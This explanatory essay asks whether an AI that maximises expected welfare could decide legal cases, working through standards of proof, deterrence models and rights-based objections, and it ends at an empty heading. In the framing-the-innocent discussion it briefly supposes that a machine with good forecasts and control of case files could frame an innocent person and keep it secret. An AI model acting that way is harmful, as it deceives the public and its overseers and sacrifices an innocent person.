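# AI that optimises expected welfare in law and policy, and what it means for due process and rights

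## What expected-welfare optimisation is, and what due process protects

To optimise expected welfare, a decision-maker lists the options, estimates how well or badly everyone would fare under each, weights every outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Policy analysts already use rough versions of this method when they compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Progress in artificial intelligence has raised the questions of whether a machine could apply it to legal and policy decisions in general, and whether it should be allowed to, since courts and legislatures now make many of those decisions through rights, fixed procedures and votes.

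Suppose a man is on trial for burglary, and a careful assessment of the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that he did it. A criminal court has to decide whether the prosecution has proved his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. With a one in five chance that he is innocent, most judges would probably say that it has not, and he would go free. A welfare maximiser would compare the effects of convicting and releasing him, including whether he would burgle again, how many other burglars a conviction would deter, what prison would do to him and his children, and the cost of imprisoning him. His guilt would matter to that calculation only through its effects. The maximiser may well release him too, but a rise in the local burglary rate could reverse its decision even if the evidence against him did not change.

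### Judging acts and judging rules

This example uses invented numbers to show how the reversal happens. Only the difference between the options matters, so an acquittal counts as zero and a conviction is scored by how much it changes the total well-being of everyone affected, compared with an acquittal. Convicting the man brings a gain if he is guilty and a loss if he is innocent. With a 0.8 probability of guilt, the expected welfare of a conviction is 0.8 times the gain minus 0.2 times the loss.

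| Gain if guilty | Loss if innocent | Expected welfare of convicting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 8 − 6 = +2 | Convict |
| 10 | 50 | 8 − 10 = −2 | Acquit |
| 15 | 50 | 12 − 10 = +2 | Convict |

The probability of guilt is 80 per cent in every row, so the verdict changes with the harm of a false conviction (finding an innocent person guilty) and the benefit of avoiding a false acquittal (clearing a guilty one). Solving the same calculation for the probability at which the two options have equal expected welfare gives a formula for the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a court may find against someone.

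The method rests on welfarism, the moral view that a decision should be judged only by its effects on people's well-being. To a welfarist, promises, rights and fair hearings matter only as far as they make people's lives better or worse. Welfarists disagree about what well-being is (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as health and friendship). Some would also give extra weight to the worst off instead of simply adding up everyone's well-being.

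They also disagree about whether to judge single acts, such as the verdict on one man, or rules. The rule "convict whenever guilt is 80 per cent likely" would put about 20 innocent people in prison for every 80 guilty ones, if the estimates were sound. It would also change how people behave. Detectives might stop looking once they reached 80 per cent, and blameless people would have reason to fear the courts. John Adams, defending British soldiers on trial for murder after the Boston Massacre of 1770, told the jury that subjects who see the innocent condemned will conclude that virtue gives them no security. This is an argument for strict proof based on its consequences. Rule-based welfarism generalises it, holding that officials should follow the rules and institutions with the best overall results, even where breaking them once looks better. So "an AI that maximises welfare" could mean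 a system that calculates each verdict afresh, or one that works out which rules serve people best and then keeps to them.

### Due process and the presumption of innocence

Due process is the set of procedures that a state owes a person before it takes away liberty, property or benefits. Its content varies by country, but Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, comes close to a common text. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty set out its meaning in detail in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007):

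- Notice: the state must tell an accused person promptly, in a language they understand, what the charge is, including the law and the general facts behind it.
- A hearing: trials are in principle oral and public, and each side must have the chance to contest the other's arguments and evidence.
- An impartial decider: judges may hold no preconceptions about the case, and the tribunal must also look impartial to a reasonable observer. The Committee allows no exceptions to this.
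- Reasons: even after a closed trial, the court must normally publish its essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning.
- Appeal: under the treaty, a convicted person may have a higher tribunal review the conviction and sentence.

These duties also apply outside criminal trials. Disputes over social security benefits fall under the article's guarantee of a fair hearing, though deportation and extradition do not. In the United States, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) lets courts weigh the value of an extra procedure against the burden it would impose, so due process already involves some balancing.

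The Committee adds that Article 14 guarantees fair procedure but not error-free judgments. A defendant may therefore get everything the treaty requires and still go to prison for something he did not do. A secret tribunal would violate the treaty even if it always reached the right answer. By the standard of an optimiser that counts only outcomes, finding a violation in that case seems perverse unless the secrecy itself does harm.

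The presumption of innocence is the rule that an accused person counts as innocent until the state has proved guilt to the required standard. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the rule puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. It also means that, before the verdict, ministers and police should not announce that a suspect is guilty, and courts should not normally show defendants in shackles or cages. States may not suspend the rule even in an emergency. However, in the Committee's view, refusing bail does not affect the presumption, which leaves considerable room for detaining people based on predictions of what they might do.

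American law came to the same standard through a case that resembles the burglar's. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), a 12-year-old boy was accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. New York law let judges decide juvenile cases on a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not reach beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but still found against the boy and sent him to a training school for 18 months, a term that the court could extend until he turned 18. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan, for the majority, held that the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime before a person can be convicted, and that this standard gives the presumption of innocence its "concrete substance".

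New York's highest court had defended the lower standard on welfare grounds, reasoning that the proceedings existed "to save the child" and that winning the case would not necessarily be in the boy's best interest. Brennan accepted that a child might need the state to step in, but not that it could do so by branding him an offender on proof too weak to convict an adult. Yet his reasons were also partly about consequences. He argued that people going about their ordinary affairs need confidence that the government cannot convict them without near certainty. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, went further. He wrote that any standard of proof trades one kind of error against the other, and that "in a rational world" the choice should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of each. He took it as a fundamental value of American society that convicting the innocent is far worse than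 acquitting the guilty. The leading American case on reasonable doubt therefore includes an opinion that rests on a right and another that weighs errors much as in the table above.

### Ten guilty men

The English jurist William Blackstone expressed Harlan's judgement in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-joking but heavily referenced survey, traces how the number varied across several legal traditions. The Roman emperor Trajan thought it better to leave one guilty man unpunished than to condemn one innocent. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, put the figure at a thousand for executions. The English chief justice John Fortescue suggested twenty in 1471, Matthew Hale five in the seventeenth century, and Benjamin Franklin a hundred. By 1823 English judges were citing Blackstone's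 version as a maxim of the law.

On these figures, releasing a hundred defendants like the burglar frees about 80 guilty people and spares about 20 innocent ones, a ratio of four to one. Anyone who accepts Hale's five, let alone Blackstone's ten, should release them all, while someone who treats Trajan's one-for-one as the limit should convict. Few lawyers would use the saying this way, and *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, points out that nobody wants courts to hit exactly ten to one. Lawyers take the saying to mean that courts should err towards acquittal when in doubt.

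Utilitarians early on distrusted the principle that it is better to let several guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. Jeremy Bentham, whom Volokh quotes, complained that writers had competed for public applause by raising the number of guilty people, until the principle implied that nobody should be punished at all. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen compared it to arming soldiers with bad guns so that they miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. He added that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing.

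Daniel Epps makes the fullest modern case against Blackstone's principle in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). On his account, the principle rose to prominence largely because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, a reason that has mostly gone. The usual defence today is that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. Epps replies that this defence looks at one case at a time and ignores how the principle changes the system around it. He argues that the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume, could even leave them worse off, and worsens a known failure in the politics of criminal justice. He concedes that the size of these effects is uncertain and claims only that they could outweigh the principle's benefits, so a reader can accept every mechanism he describes and still doubt that they do.

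### Democratic legitimacy

A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people it binds have made or authorised it through procedures that treat them as equals. In practice, this requires elections, laws passed by an accountable legislature, and some way for citizens to change both the rules and the officials who apply them. A ruler who governed without anyone's consent would lack democratic legitimacy, even if they governed wisely and achieved good results.

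It can also conflict with due process. New York's elected legislature had enacted the weaker standard of proof for children, and three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court would have upheld it. Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Stewart, saw no constitutional reason to override the states' legislative judgement. Justice Black noted that the Constitution provides for counsel, indictment and juries but does not mention reasonable doubt, and he preferred its written words to the "shifting, day-to-day standards of fairness of individual judges". His worry about judges using their own standards applies with more force to a machine that has its own estimate of what is good for people.

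### Three kinds of system

Arguments about AI in law often run together three quite different things. Evidence about one of them may tell us little about the others.

Statistical tools optimise a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what their users care about. The best-known example is the risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something such as miss court or be rearrested. A court that uses one may want to reduce crime, but the score predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. It also leaves out the harm that detention does to a defendant's job or family. Bad results may therefore come from the narrow target rather than from the idea of maximising welfare.

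Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and draft documents. A judge might use one to summarise a file or draft an order. The model has no explicit welfare total to maximise. Whether its answers give more weight to good consequences or to legal rules depends on its training and on what the user asks.

The third system is a hypothetical machine that chooses whichever verdict, sentence or policy has the highest expected welfare for everyone affected. It would need a way to measure and compare well-being, reliable forecasts of each decision's effects, and the authority to act on the result.

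In late 2026 the first two are in use and the third is not. Courts and police forces in several countries use risk scores. Language models have spread quickly, though the figures on their use are weak. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the law professor Harry Surden told a Stanford conference in April that over 60 per cent of US federal judges had used AI at least once in their work. That figure covers AI of any kind and includes judges who used it only once. At the same event, a San Diego judge described a survey of 135 colleagues. Only 10 to 12 per cent responded, perhaps fifteen people, and several of them had stopped using the tools after getting inaccurate information. She also said that a California appellate court had reprimanded a trial judge in March for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

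The trend extends beyond the United States. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, told the General Assembly in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that judicial systems around the world were adopting AI. Mexico was piloting a judicial tool called Sor Juana in spring 2025, according to *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* (2025), an account by the International Association of Judges. In a statement published by Scoop, *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, Satterthwaite maintained that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. If she is right, the hypothetical maximiser could advise a court but not act as one.

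### Four positions and where they part

Welfarists see standards of proof and other legal safeguards as ways to limit harm, and would let a system that estimates the harms better reset them. Defenders of rights answer that an innocent person's claim not to be punished is a side constraint, a limit on what may be done to someone regardless of how much others would gain. Rule-based welfarists expect a competent maximiser to keep due process because they think it produces the best results. Those who start from democratic legitimacy hold that the people bound by a decision must settle what counts as welfare, however good the machine's forecasts are.

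Five questions divide them:

- Can anyone measure the cost of a false conviction against that of a false acquittal well enough to set legal rules by it?
- What happened to defendants and benefit claimants where officials brought in risk scores and automated decisions?
- Do today's language models, asked to decide legal cases, follow the rules or the consequences?
- Can engineers build rights into an optimising system so that they hold when breaking them would pay?
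- Can courts and citizens keep machine-made decisions contestable, so that a person can in practice learn the grounds of a decision, dispute them and get it changed?

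## The welfarist case: standards of proof set by their consequences

Welfarists turn Justice Harlan's comparison of the two kinds of error in *Winship* into arithmetic. Let C be the cost of a false conviction, A the cost of a false acquittal and p the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. A court that convicts has a 1 − p chance of punishing an innocent person, so the expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) × C. The expected cost of acquitting is p × A. Convicting is the better option when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × A, which rearranges to:

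p > C / (C + A)

If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, the "more likely than not" standard used in civil cases. The burglar's verdict changed because the loss if he is innocent (C) rose from 30 to 50 while the gain from convicting him (A) stayed at 10. This raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.83, above the 0.80 probability of his guilt.

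Only the ratio of C to A matters, which undercuts the common argument that criminal cases need strict proof because the defendant has so much to lose. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) points out that high stakes also make false acquittals worse, and that multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. On this view, a murder trial needs stricter proof than a shoplifting trial only if the ratio is higher for murder. Kaplow compares courts with doctors. Before saying that it is better for ten sick patients to go untreated than for one healthy patient to have surgery, anyone would ask how dangerous the disease and the operation are.

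### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

"Ten to one" can refer to two different ratios, how bad a false conviction is compared with a false acquittal, or how many guilty people a court frees for every innocent person it convicts. The two hypothetical courts below each try 1,000 people and convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.91.

| Court | Strength of the cases | False convictions | False acquittals |
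|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 defendants at 0.95, 400 at 0.05 | 30 | 20 |
| South | 500 defendants at 0.92, 500 at 0.88 | 40 | 440 |

North frees fewer than one guilty person for every innocent person it convicts, while South frees eleven. Both apply the same standard of proof and take the same view of how bad each error is. The difference comes entirely from the strength of the cases that police and prosecutors bring.

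In a more extreme example from Kaplow, the police ticket parked cars at random and courts uphold half the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter does not reduce a driver's risk of punishment, so nobody pays. Every ticketed driver is therefore guilty, and the courts never punish an innocent one. This absurd system would get a perfect score if courts were judged by their ratio of correct to mistaken convictions.

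### Innocent people on both sides

The size of A depends on who gets hurt when a guilty person goes free. In an essay on probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how strong the evidence must be for citizens to have less to fear from the courts' mistakes than from the new crimes of a guilty man who was released and the crimes of others encouraged by his escape. Both sides of this comparison are harms to innocent people. Kaplow, who quotes Laplace, finds the same idea in Adam Smith ("mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent") and in Robert Nozick. Although Nozick is best known for defending side constraints, he wrote in 1974 that the most effective system is the one that minimises the undeserved harm he himself can expect, whether from unjust punishment or from crime.

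The philosopher Larry Laudan and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen developed the point in *Deadly Dilemmas* (2008), arguing that false acquittals also endanger innocent people and that it is a mistake to judge a standard of proof only by the errors in verdicts. In a later essay, Laudan combined crime statistics with conjectures about how often courts convict the innocent. He concluded that people are at least a hundred times as likely to suffer a serious violent crime as to be wrongly convicted of one. Kaplow suspects that people overlook this because the defendant is in the courtroom and the future victims are not.

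The gap between the two risks in Laudan's comparison, violent crime and false conviction, matters because it means that a small percentage fall in crime could justify a large percentage rise in false convictions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a citizen's yearly risk of violent crime is 1 in 100 and the risk of a false conviction is 1 in 100,000, and that a legislature lowers the standard of proof, which doubles the risk of a false conviction. If the two harms were equally bad, a 0.1 per cent fall in violent crime would make up for the increase. If a false conviction were ten times as bad, crime would have to fall by 1 per cent.

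However, it does not show that crime would fall even by that much. Changing the standard of proof does little about crimes that never reach a court because nobody reports or solves them. Laudan's rate of false convictions was also partly guesswork. Convicting the wrong person can leave the real offender free, and if the police would otherwise have caught him, the false conviction does the harm of a false acquittal as well as its own. If C and A are equal, this raises the threshold from 0.50 to as much as 0.67.

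### A different standard for each defendant

So far A has been the harm from freeing an average guilty defendant. A welfare maximiser has no reason to use the average if it can estimate the harm for each person. Suppose the police arrest two men for the same burglary, and the evidence makes each 60 per cent likely to be guilty. C is 10 for both. The first has a job and no criminal record, so A is only 1 and his threshold is 0.91. The court acquits him. A risk score predicts that the second man will commit many more burglaries, which raises A to 15. His threshold is 10/25, or 0.40, and the court convicts him. It would convict him even if he were only 45 per cent likely to be guilty, and so more likely innocent than guilty.

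Little seems to remain of the presumption of innocence here. The UN Human Rights Committee's version gives every accused person the benefit of the doubt, but the second man gets less of it because of crimes he has not committed yet. He can defend himself with better evidence about the burglary only if it brings the probability of his guilt below 0.40.

American courts already try to stop a defendant's past from counting against him in this way. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), discussed in Allen and Stein's *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), a man charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction offered to admit the conviction so that the jury would not hear about the violent crime behind it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because jurors might take the old crime as a sign that he was violent by nature. If a court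 estimated A from his record, the old crime would still count against him, by lowering the standard of proof that the prosecution had to meet.

A consistent maximiser would go further. Imprisoning a likely burglar prevents his future burglaries whether or not he committed this one, so the benefit should also reduce C, the harm of convicting him by mistake. If the benefit is worth 6, C falls from 10 to 4 and, with A still at 15, the threshold drops to 4/19, or 0.21. If it is worth 10 or more, the threshold is zero, and the court would imprison him with no evidence that he had committed the burglary. The trial would then serve no purpose, and the state would be detaining people because it considers them dangerous.

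C also varies between people. Wrongly imprisoning a surgeon with three children probably does more total harm than wrongly imprisoning an unemployed man who lives alone. If C is 20 for the surgeon and 5 for the unemployed man, and A is 1 for both, the court needs a probability of guilt of 0.95 to convict her but only 0.83 to convict him.

Some welfarists would object that a single standard of proof for everyone works better in the long run. That is a claim about how people and officials respond to rules, and the formula C/(C + A) omits those responses unless C and A include their effects.

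### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow tries to account for how people respond to the law. He thinks weighing the harm of the two possible errors suits a doctor deciding whether to operate, or a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, but not most criminal and civil law, whose main purpose is to influence what people do before they come to court.

His basic model has two groups of people. One group can do something that benefits them and harms others, such as dumping factory waste in a river. The other can do something harmless that a court might mistake for the harmful act. People in both groups act only if their personal benefit exceeds the expected sanction, which is the chance of entering the legal system times the chance of losing there times the penalty. Harmful acts usually leave stronger evidence than harmless ones, but the strength of the evidence overlaps, so courts will make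 some mistakes whatever the standard of proof.

Suppose that courts now accept slightly weaker evidence. Both groups lose more often, and the expected sanction rises for both. This has two effects:

- Deterrence: say the expected sanction for the harmful act rises from 100 to 110. People who stood to gain less than 100 were already holding back, and those who stand to gain more than 110 carry on. The change deters only the people in between, whose average gain is about 105. If each act does harm of 300, deterring one produces a net gain of 195, or "almost 200" as Kaplow puts it.
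- Chilling: for the harmless act, the expected sanction rises from 10 to 12. People who would have gained between 10 and 12 now give up something that hurt nobody, and society loses about 11 each time.

Multiplying each figure by the number of people who change their behaviour gives the total gain and loss. On these figures, deterring one harmful act makes up for discouraging about 18 harmless ones. If changing the standard of proof stops 100 factories from dumping waste and discourages 1,000 lawful businesses, the gain is 19,500 (195 each) and the loss is 11,000 (11 each). If it discourages 2,000 businesses, the loss rises to 22,000, and the courts should have left the standard alone.

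The balance of gains and losses shifts as the law gets tougher. If the expected sanction for dumping waste had risen from 275 to 285, deterring one more act would have gained only about 20, because the factories still dumping would be those with the most to gain from it. If the expected sanction on the harmless act had risen from 60 to 62, each chilled act would have meant a loss of about 61. The best standard is the one at which a further small change would bring equal gains and losses.

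Subtracting the offender's gain makes sense for a factory that saves the cost of treating its waste, but counting a robber's enjoyment of the loot is much odder. Kaplow acknowledges the controversy and says that one can leave the offender's gain out, in which case deterring such an act is worth the full 300.

The calculation makes no direct use of the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is what jurors think they are there to decide. Kaplow accepts, in a line that Allen and Stein quote against him, that the best evidence threshold "could be associated with any ex post probability whatsoever". The rule that maximises welfare might therefore require near certainty of guilt for some offences and let courts convict people who are probably innocent for others.

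### Could stricter proof convict more innocent people?

Kaplow claims that a stricter standard can increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. Suppose that 100 honest share traders a year end up in court because their trades look like fraud, and one in ten loses, which makes ten mistakes. A stricter standard cuts their chance of losing to one in twenty. Trading now feels safer and more people take it up, so 300 honest traders end up in court and fifteen lose, five more than before. A welfarist might still welcome the change because of the extra honest trading, which is another reason Kaplow distrusts error counts.

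For murder and car theft, by contrast, an investigation begins only after someone has committed the crime. A stricter standard of proof weakens deterrence, so there are more crimes to investigate and more innocent people become suspects. Epps makes a similar point about the side effects of Blackstone's principle. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), a mathematical version of the theory, shows that false findings of guilt can rise by either route. Kaplow also finds that giving special weight to the harm of punishing the innocent does not necessarily favour stricter proof, because the stricter rule may bring more innocent people before the courts.

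These results show that a stricter standard of proof could increase false convictions, but not how often it does. For ordinary crime, this would require a large increase in the number of innocent suspects. If a stricter standard cuts an innocent suspect's chance of conviction from 5 per cent to 4, the number of innocent suspects must rise by more than a quarter before false convictions increase. A modest change in the standard seems unlikely to cause that.

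Allen and Stein instead reply that if more innocent people stand trial, any given defendant is less likely to be guilty before anyone hears the evidence, so the prosecution will find it harder to get a conviction. This would be true if judges and jurors knew that the mix of defendants had changed and adjusted for it. But a juror sees only one case, and some legal scholars think jurors should ignore such background odds altogether, so it is doubtful that a real jury would make the adjustment.

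### What would a court need to know?

There is also a more basic dispute about background odds. Suppose that a medical test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people, and that one person in a thousand has the disease. If a thousand people take the test, it will flag the sick person and about ten healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being ill. Allen and Stein use this example to argue that strong evidence is not enough, because a decision-maker who ignores how common the disease is, or how common guilt is among people like the defendant, will get the probabilities badly wrong.

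Kaplow's *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) draws the same distinction between how strongly evidence favours guilt and how likely guilt is. Evidence that accompanies 1 in 100 harmful acts and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones favours guilt by ten to one. But if 100 harmless acts reach the courts for every harmful one, a defendant facing that evidence is only about 9 per cent likely to be guilty. Kaplow argues that background odds have no central role when the aim is to influence conduct in advance. The threshold should then depend on how many harmful acts it deters and how many harmless ones it discourages. He had also warned that the best rule for treating patients differs from the best rule for deterring harm, so the medical example does not refute him. But it does show that he would accept a court knowingly punishing someone who is probably innocent in order to deter others.

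The practical objection is stronger because it does not depend on a view of probability. Harm and benefit vary even within a single offence such as trespass. Allen and Stein list someone strolling across a field, a couple parked on private land, someone dumping clean soil and someone dumping toxic waste, each of whom would need a separate threshold. People would also learn to exploit the thresholds, so officials would have to keep recalculating them. Allen and Stein call the cost of this information "essentially, infinite". They exaggerate, but Kaplow concedes that the evidence for practical recommendations "is not readily available". He adds that applying a more-likely-than-not rule properly would take much the same information.

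Allen and Stein answer that no court applies the rule that way. They say judges and jurors decide which side's story explains the evidence better. Allen and Stein prefer this method to statistics because statistics stay the same whether a claim is true or false. If one company owns 80 per cent of the buses in a town, the statistics give an 80 per cent chance that it was responsible for any accident involving an unidentified bus, even one the claimant has made up. A witness who saw the bus is more useful because she would probably have said something different if the facts had been different. In 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a claim that rested on similar evidence about bus routes.

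An AI system could process far more information than a legislature, which weakens the complaint about cost. But it could not process information that nobody has collected. Court files do not record people who decided not to open a lawful business for fear of prosecution, and Kaplow's calculation depends on knowing how many such people there are.

Allen and Stein also think Kaplow is wrong to balance harm and benefit through the standard of proof, because legislatures and courts already do this when they define offences. Murder and robbery are crimes because they do great harm and little or no good, and the requirement of a guilty mind protects people who cause harm without knowing it. The standard of proof then only has to help the court find out what happened. If strict proof lets too many guilty people escape, the legislature can raise the penalties, as the economist Gary Becker proposed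 in 1968. When a guilty person's chance of conviction halves, doubling the sentence restores the expected punishment.

The two sides are closer on this point than they appear. Kaplow finds that when penalties are fines that cost society nothing to impose, raising both the fines and the standard of proof can keep deterrence the same while discouraging fewer harmless acts. Prison is a harder case because it is expensive and innocent people who were still convicted would serve longer sentences.

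### Officials who abuse their power

Kaplow's basic model takes the intensity of policing as fixed and leaves out officials who pursue people for reasons of their own. Official abuse is also not among the seven factors in his main calculation, though he recognises that it happens. He notes that an officer under pressure to bring in fines might respond to a fall in speeding by ticketing careful drivers. He also acknowledges that demanding strong evidence makes it harder for police and prosecutors to go after a regime's political opponents, and calls this one of the familiar justifications for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

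A welfarist can add it as a further cost, which would usually favour stricter proof. The difficulty is greater when each defendant has a different threshold, because whoever estimates A then decides how much evidence the state needs. If C is 10, a government that puts the danger from a dissident at 90 can convict him on a 10 per cent probability of guilt. It can do this by exaggerating a forecast that nobody can check until years later, without forging any evidence about the crime.

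### Can fairness leave everyone worse off?

All these calculations assume that only well-being matters. Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell defend that assumption in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness apart from its effects on well-being must sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everyone.

In a hypothetical town, all residents face the same risk of burglary and the same risk of false accusation. Under a strict standard of proof, each has an expected well-being of 50. A laxer standard would convict more innocent people but prevent enough burglaries to raise the figure to 52. A judge who keeps the strict standard because convicting the innocent is unfair is choosing the worse prospect for every resident, including those who will later be falsely accused.

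The example depends on judging people's prospects before anything has happened. Once the trials are over, an innocent man in prison is worse off under the laxer standard, even if it improved his prospects at the start. In real towns, the risks are also uneven. A teenager in a heavily policed district has more to fear from a false accusation than a judge does, so a standard that raises average well-being may lower his. Kaplow's model of proof omits such questions of distribution.

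The standard of proof that maximises welfare also depends on what counts as well-being. If residents hate living under courts that accept weak proof, their distress belongs in the total, and Kaplow and Shavell allow a taste for fairness to count like any other preference. But that taste counts only to the extent that people have it. If a town's residents do not mind when the courts convict innocent outsiders, this part of the calculation gives the outsiders no protection.

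Kaplow and Shavell have a more abstract argument for societies in which people's risks differ. Suppose two policies leave each person equally well off, but only one has fair trials. If fairness matters in itself, the policy with fair trials is better. Suppose everyone under the other policy then receives a small benefit, such as a penny. If fairness has a definite weight, a small enough benefit will not outweigh it. The policy with fair trials is therefore still judged better, although everyone would be better off under the other.

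This works only if fairness can be weighed against small sums of money. Someone could hold instead that fairness decides every question except where one option is better for everybody. That view never leaves everyone worse off, but it is hard to combine with adding up welfare. Suppose a fair policy gives two people 5 each, an unfair one gives them 100 and 0, and another unfair one gives them 6 each. Fairness favours 5 each over 100 and 0, and everyone prefers 6 each to 5 each, but total welfare favours 100 and 0 over 6 each, so the ranking is circular. Anyone who wants to keep both fairness and the rule about unanimous gains has to give up maximising welfare, even when choosing between equally unfair options.

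## The rights case: why the innocent may not be traded off

Defenders of rights would rather give up maximising welfare than let a state punish someone it knows to be innocent. In their best-known example, from the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey, a small-town sheriff expects riots that will kill hundreds of people, and he can prevent them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

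A welfare maximiser can often agree that the sheriff should refuse to frame an innocent man, because the truth might come out and destroy trust in the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing leaves a 90 per cent chance of a riot that would kill 200 people, or 180 expected deaths. Framing the man causes one death, and exposure would do as much harm as another 1,000. On this reasoning, the sheriff should refuse if the chance of exposure is above about 18 per cent and frame the man if it is lower.

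McCloskey answered by changing the story so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart concedes that a critic can always strengthen the story until a consistent utilitarian has to say that the sheriff must frame the man.

One such case is enough to show that maximising welfare is not always right, however rarely a real sheriff faces the choice. If it were always right, framing the man would be right, but framing him is wrong. The case does not show that rights are absolute, since someone could condemn this sheriff and still think that saving a million lives would have justified framing the man. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, adds that judging rules instead of acts does not solve the problem. The reason, Smart says, is that an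 unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

Smart accepted the conclusion but disliked it, and hoped that such a case would never arise. He also pointed out that his opponents have to accept hundreds of painful deaths. His hope relies partly on the fact that real sheriffs can seldom be confident of keeping such a secret. A machine with better forecasts and control of the case files could sometimes be confident, and would then have less reason to refuse.

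Binder and Smith's *Framed* gives a different reply, based on the history of utilitarianism. It argues that Jeremy Bentham meant utility as a test for public debate about policy, under a government that citizens can see is pursuing their good. That rules out deceiving the public, and therefore framing innocent people. This argument defends Bentham, but not a system that simply picks whichever option has the highest expected welfare.

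Another way out is to let legislators maximise welfare while judges look only at guilt. Byas argues in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* that this only moves the problem from the courts to the legislature. In one example, vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature makes blasphemy a crime, punished mostly by fines. A legislature that wants the best consequences passes the law, and honest judges then convict peaceful people who really did break it. Byas thinks this has the same faults as framing someone, because it sacrifices some people for others and lets a mob's threats decide what is right. He claims only that these faults are equally serious in both cases, and leaves open whether they are fatal.

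### Separate persons and side constraints

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the classic explanation of what goes wrong. A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism, Rawls argued, applies this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But when an innocent man is framed to prevent a riot, he suffers the harm and other people get the benefit.

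This cannot be the whole explanation, because taxes also take from some people to benefit others, and Rawls did not oppose taxes. A utilitarian can add that counting everyone's well-being equally is a way of taking each person seriously. Something more specific has to explain why the state may take the man's money but not his life.

Robert Nozick offered an explanation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the book took Rawls's case against judging by consequences further. Nozick noticed that caring about rights is not enough to save the scapegoat, because rioters violate rights too. A sheriff who wanted to minimise violations would frame one man to prevent hundreds of murders. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. In his view, rights are side constraints and not a quantity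 to maximise, so the sheriff must not kill the innocent man even to stop other people from killing.

Critics find it odd to care so much about violations yet refuse to reduce their number. Nozick replied that there are only individuals, with no larger social being that gains when one of them loses, so the sheriff would be using one person for the benefit of others. However, he declined to say whether a constraint still holds when breaking it would avert a catastrophe. The philosopher Kai Nielsen, whom Byas discusses, asked whether anyone would let the universe be destroyed to avoid punishing one innocent person. Someone who would punish the innocent person in that case still disagrees with a maximiser, who would frame one man to save two.

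### The moral harm of a false conviction

Ronald Dworkin's essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure", in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), explains why a false conviction is worse than the suffering it causes. He distinguishes the "bare harm" of a punishment, such as pain, lost liberty and ruined plans, from the "moral harm" of suffering an injustice. Moral harm does not depend on what anyone feels or knows. If we discover that a man executed decades ago was innocent, we learn that his execution was worse than we had thought, although nobody's suffering has changed.

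Bare and moral harm can differ greatly. Dworkin imagines a community that executes an old, sick and feeble man for treason he did not commit. The bare harm may be small, because he had little time left, but the moral harm is very great. In the welfarist formula, his age and illness would lower C, the harm done by a false conviction, so the court could convict him on weaker evidence. Under the same formula, the court needed a 0.95 probability of guilt to convict the surgeon but only 0.83 to convict the unemployed man. If most of C is moral harm, which is the same for both, these differences largely disappear.

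Dworkin then describes a "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He thinks this is not a contradiction, because framing someone involves a lie and an honest mistake does not. But the combination is strange, because the society treats injustice as a special harm only when officials cause it deliberately.

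A welfarist can reply that moral harm is just a name for our disapproval, because an injustice that nobody suffers from or even knows about leaves no one worse off. Dworkin anticipates this and says that his argument would survive if we called the injustice a cost to the situation rather than to the person. He then doesn't need to show that anyone is worse off, but people who think that only well-being matters will still refuse to count the cost.

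### Calling a person to answer

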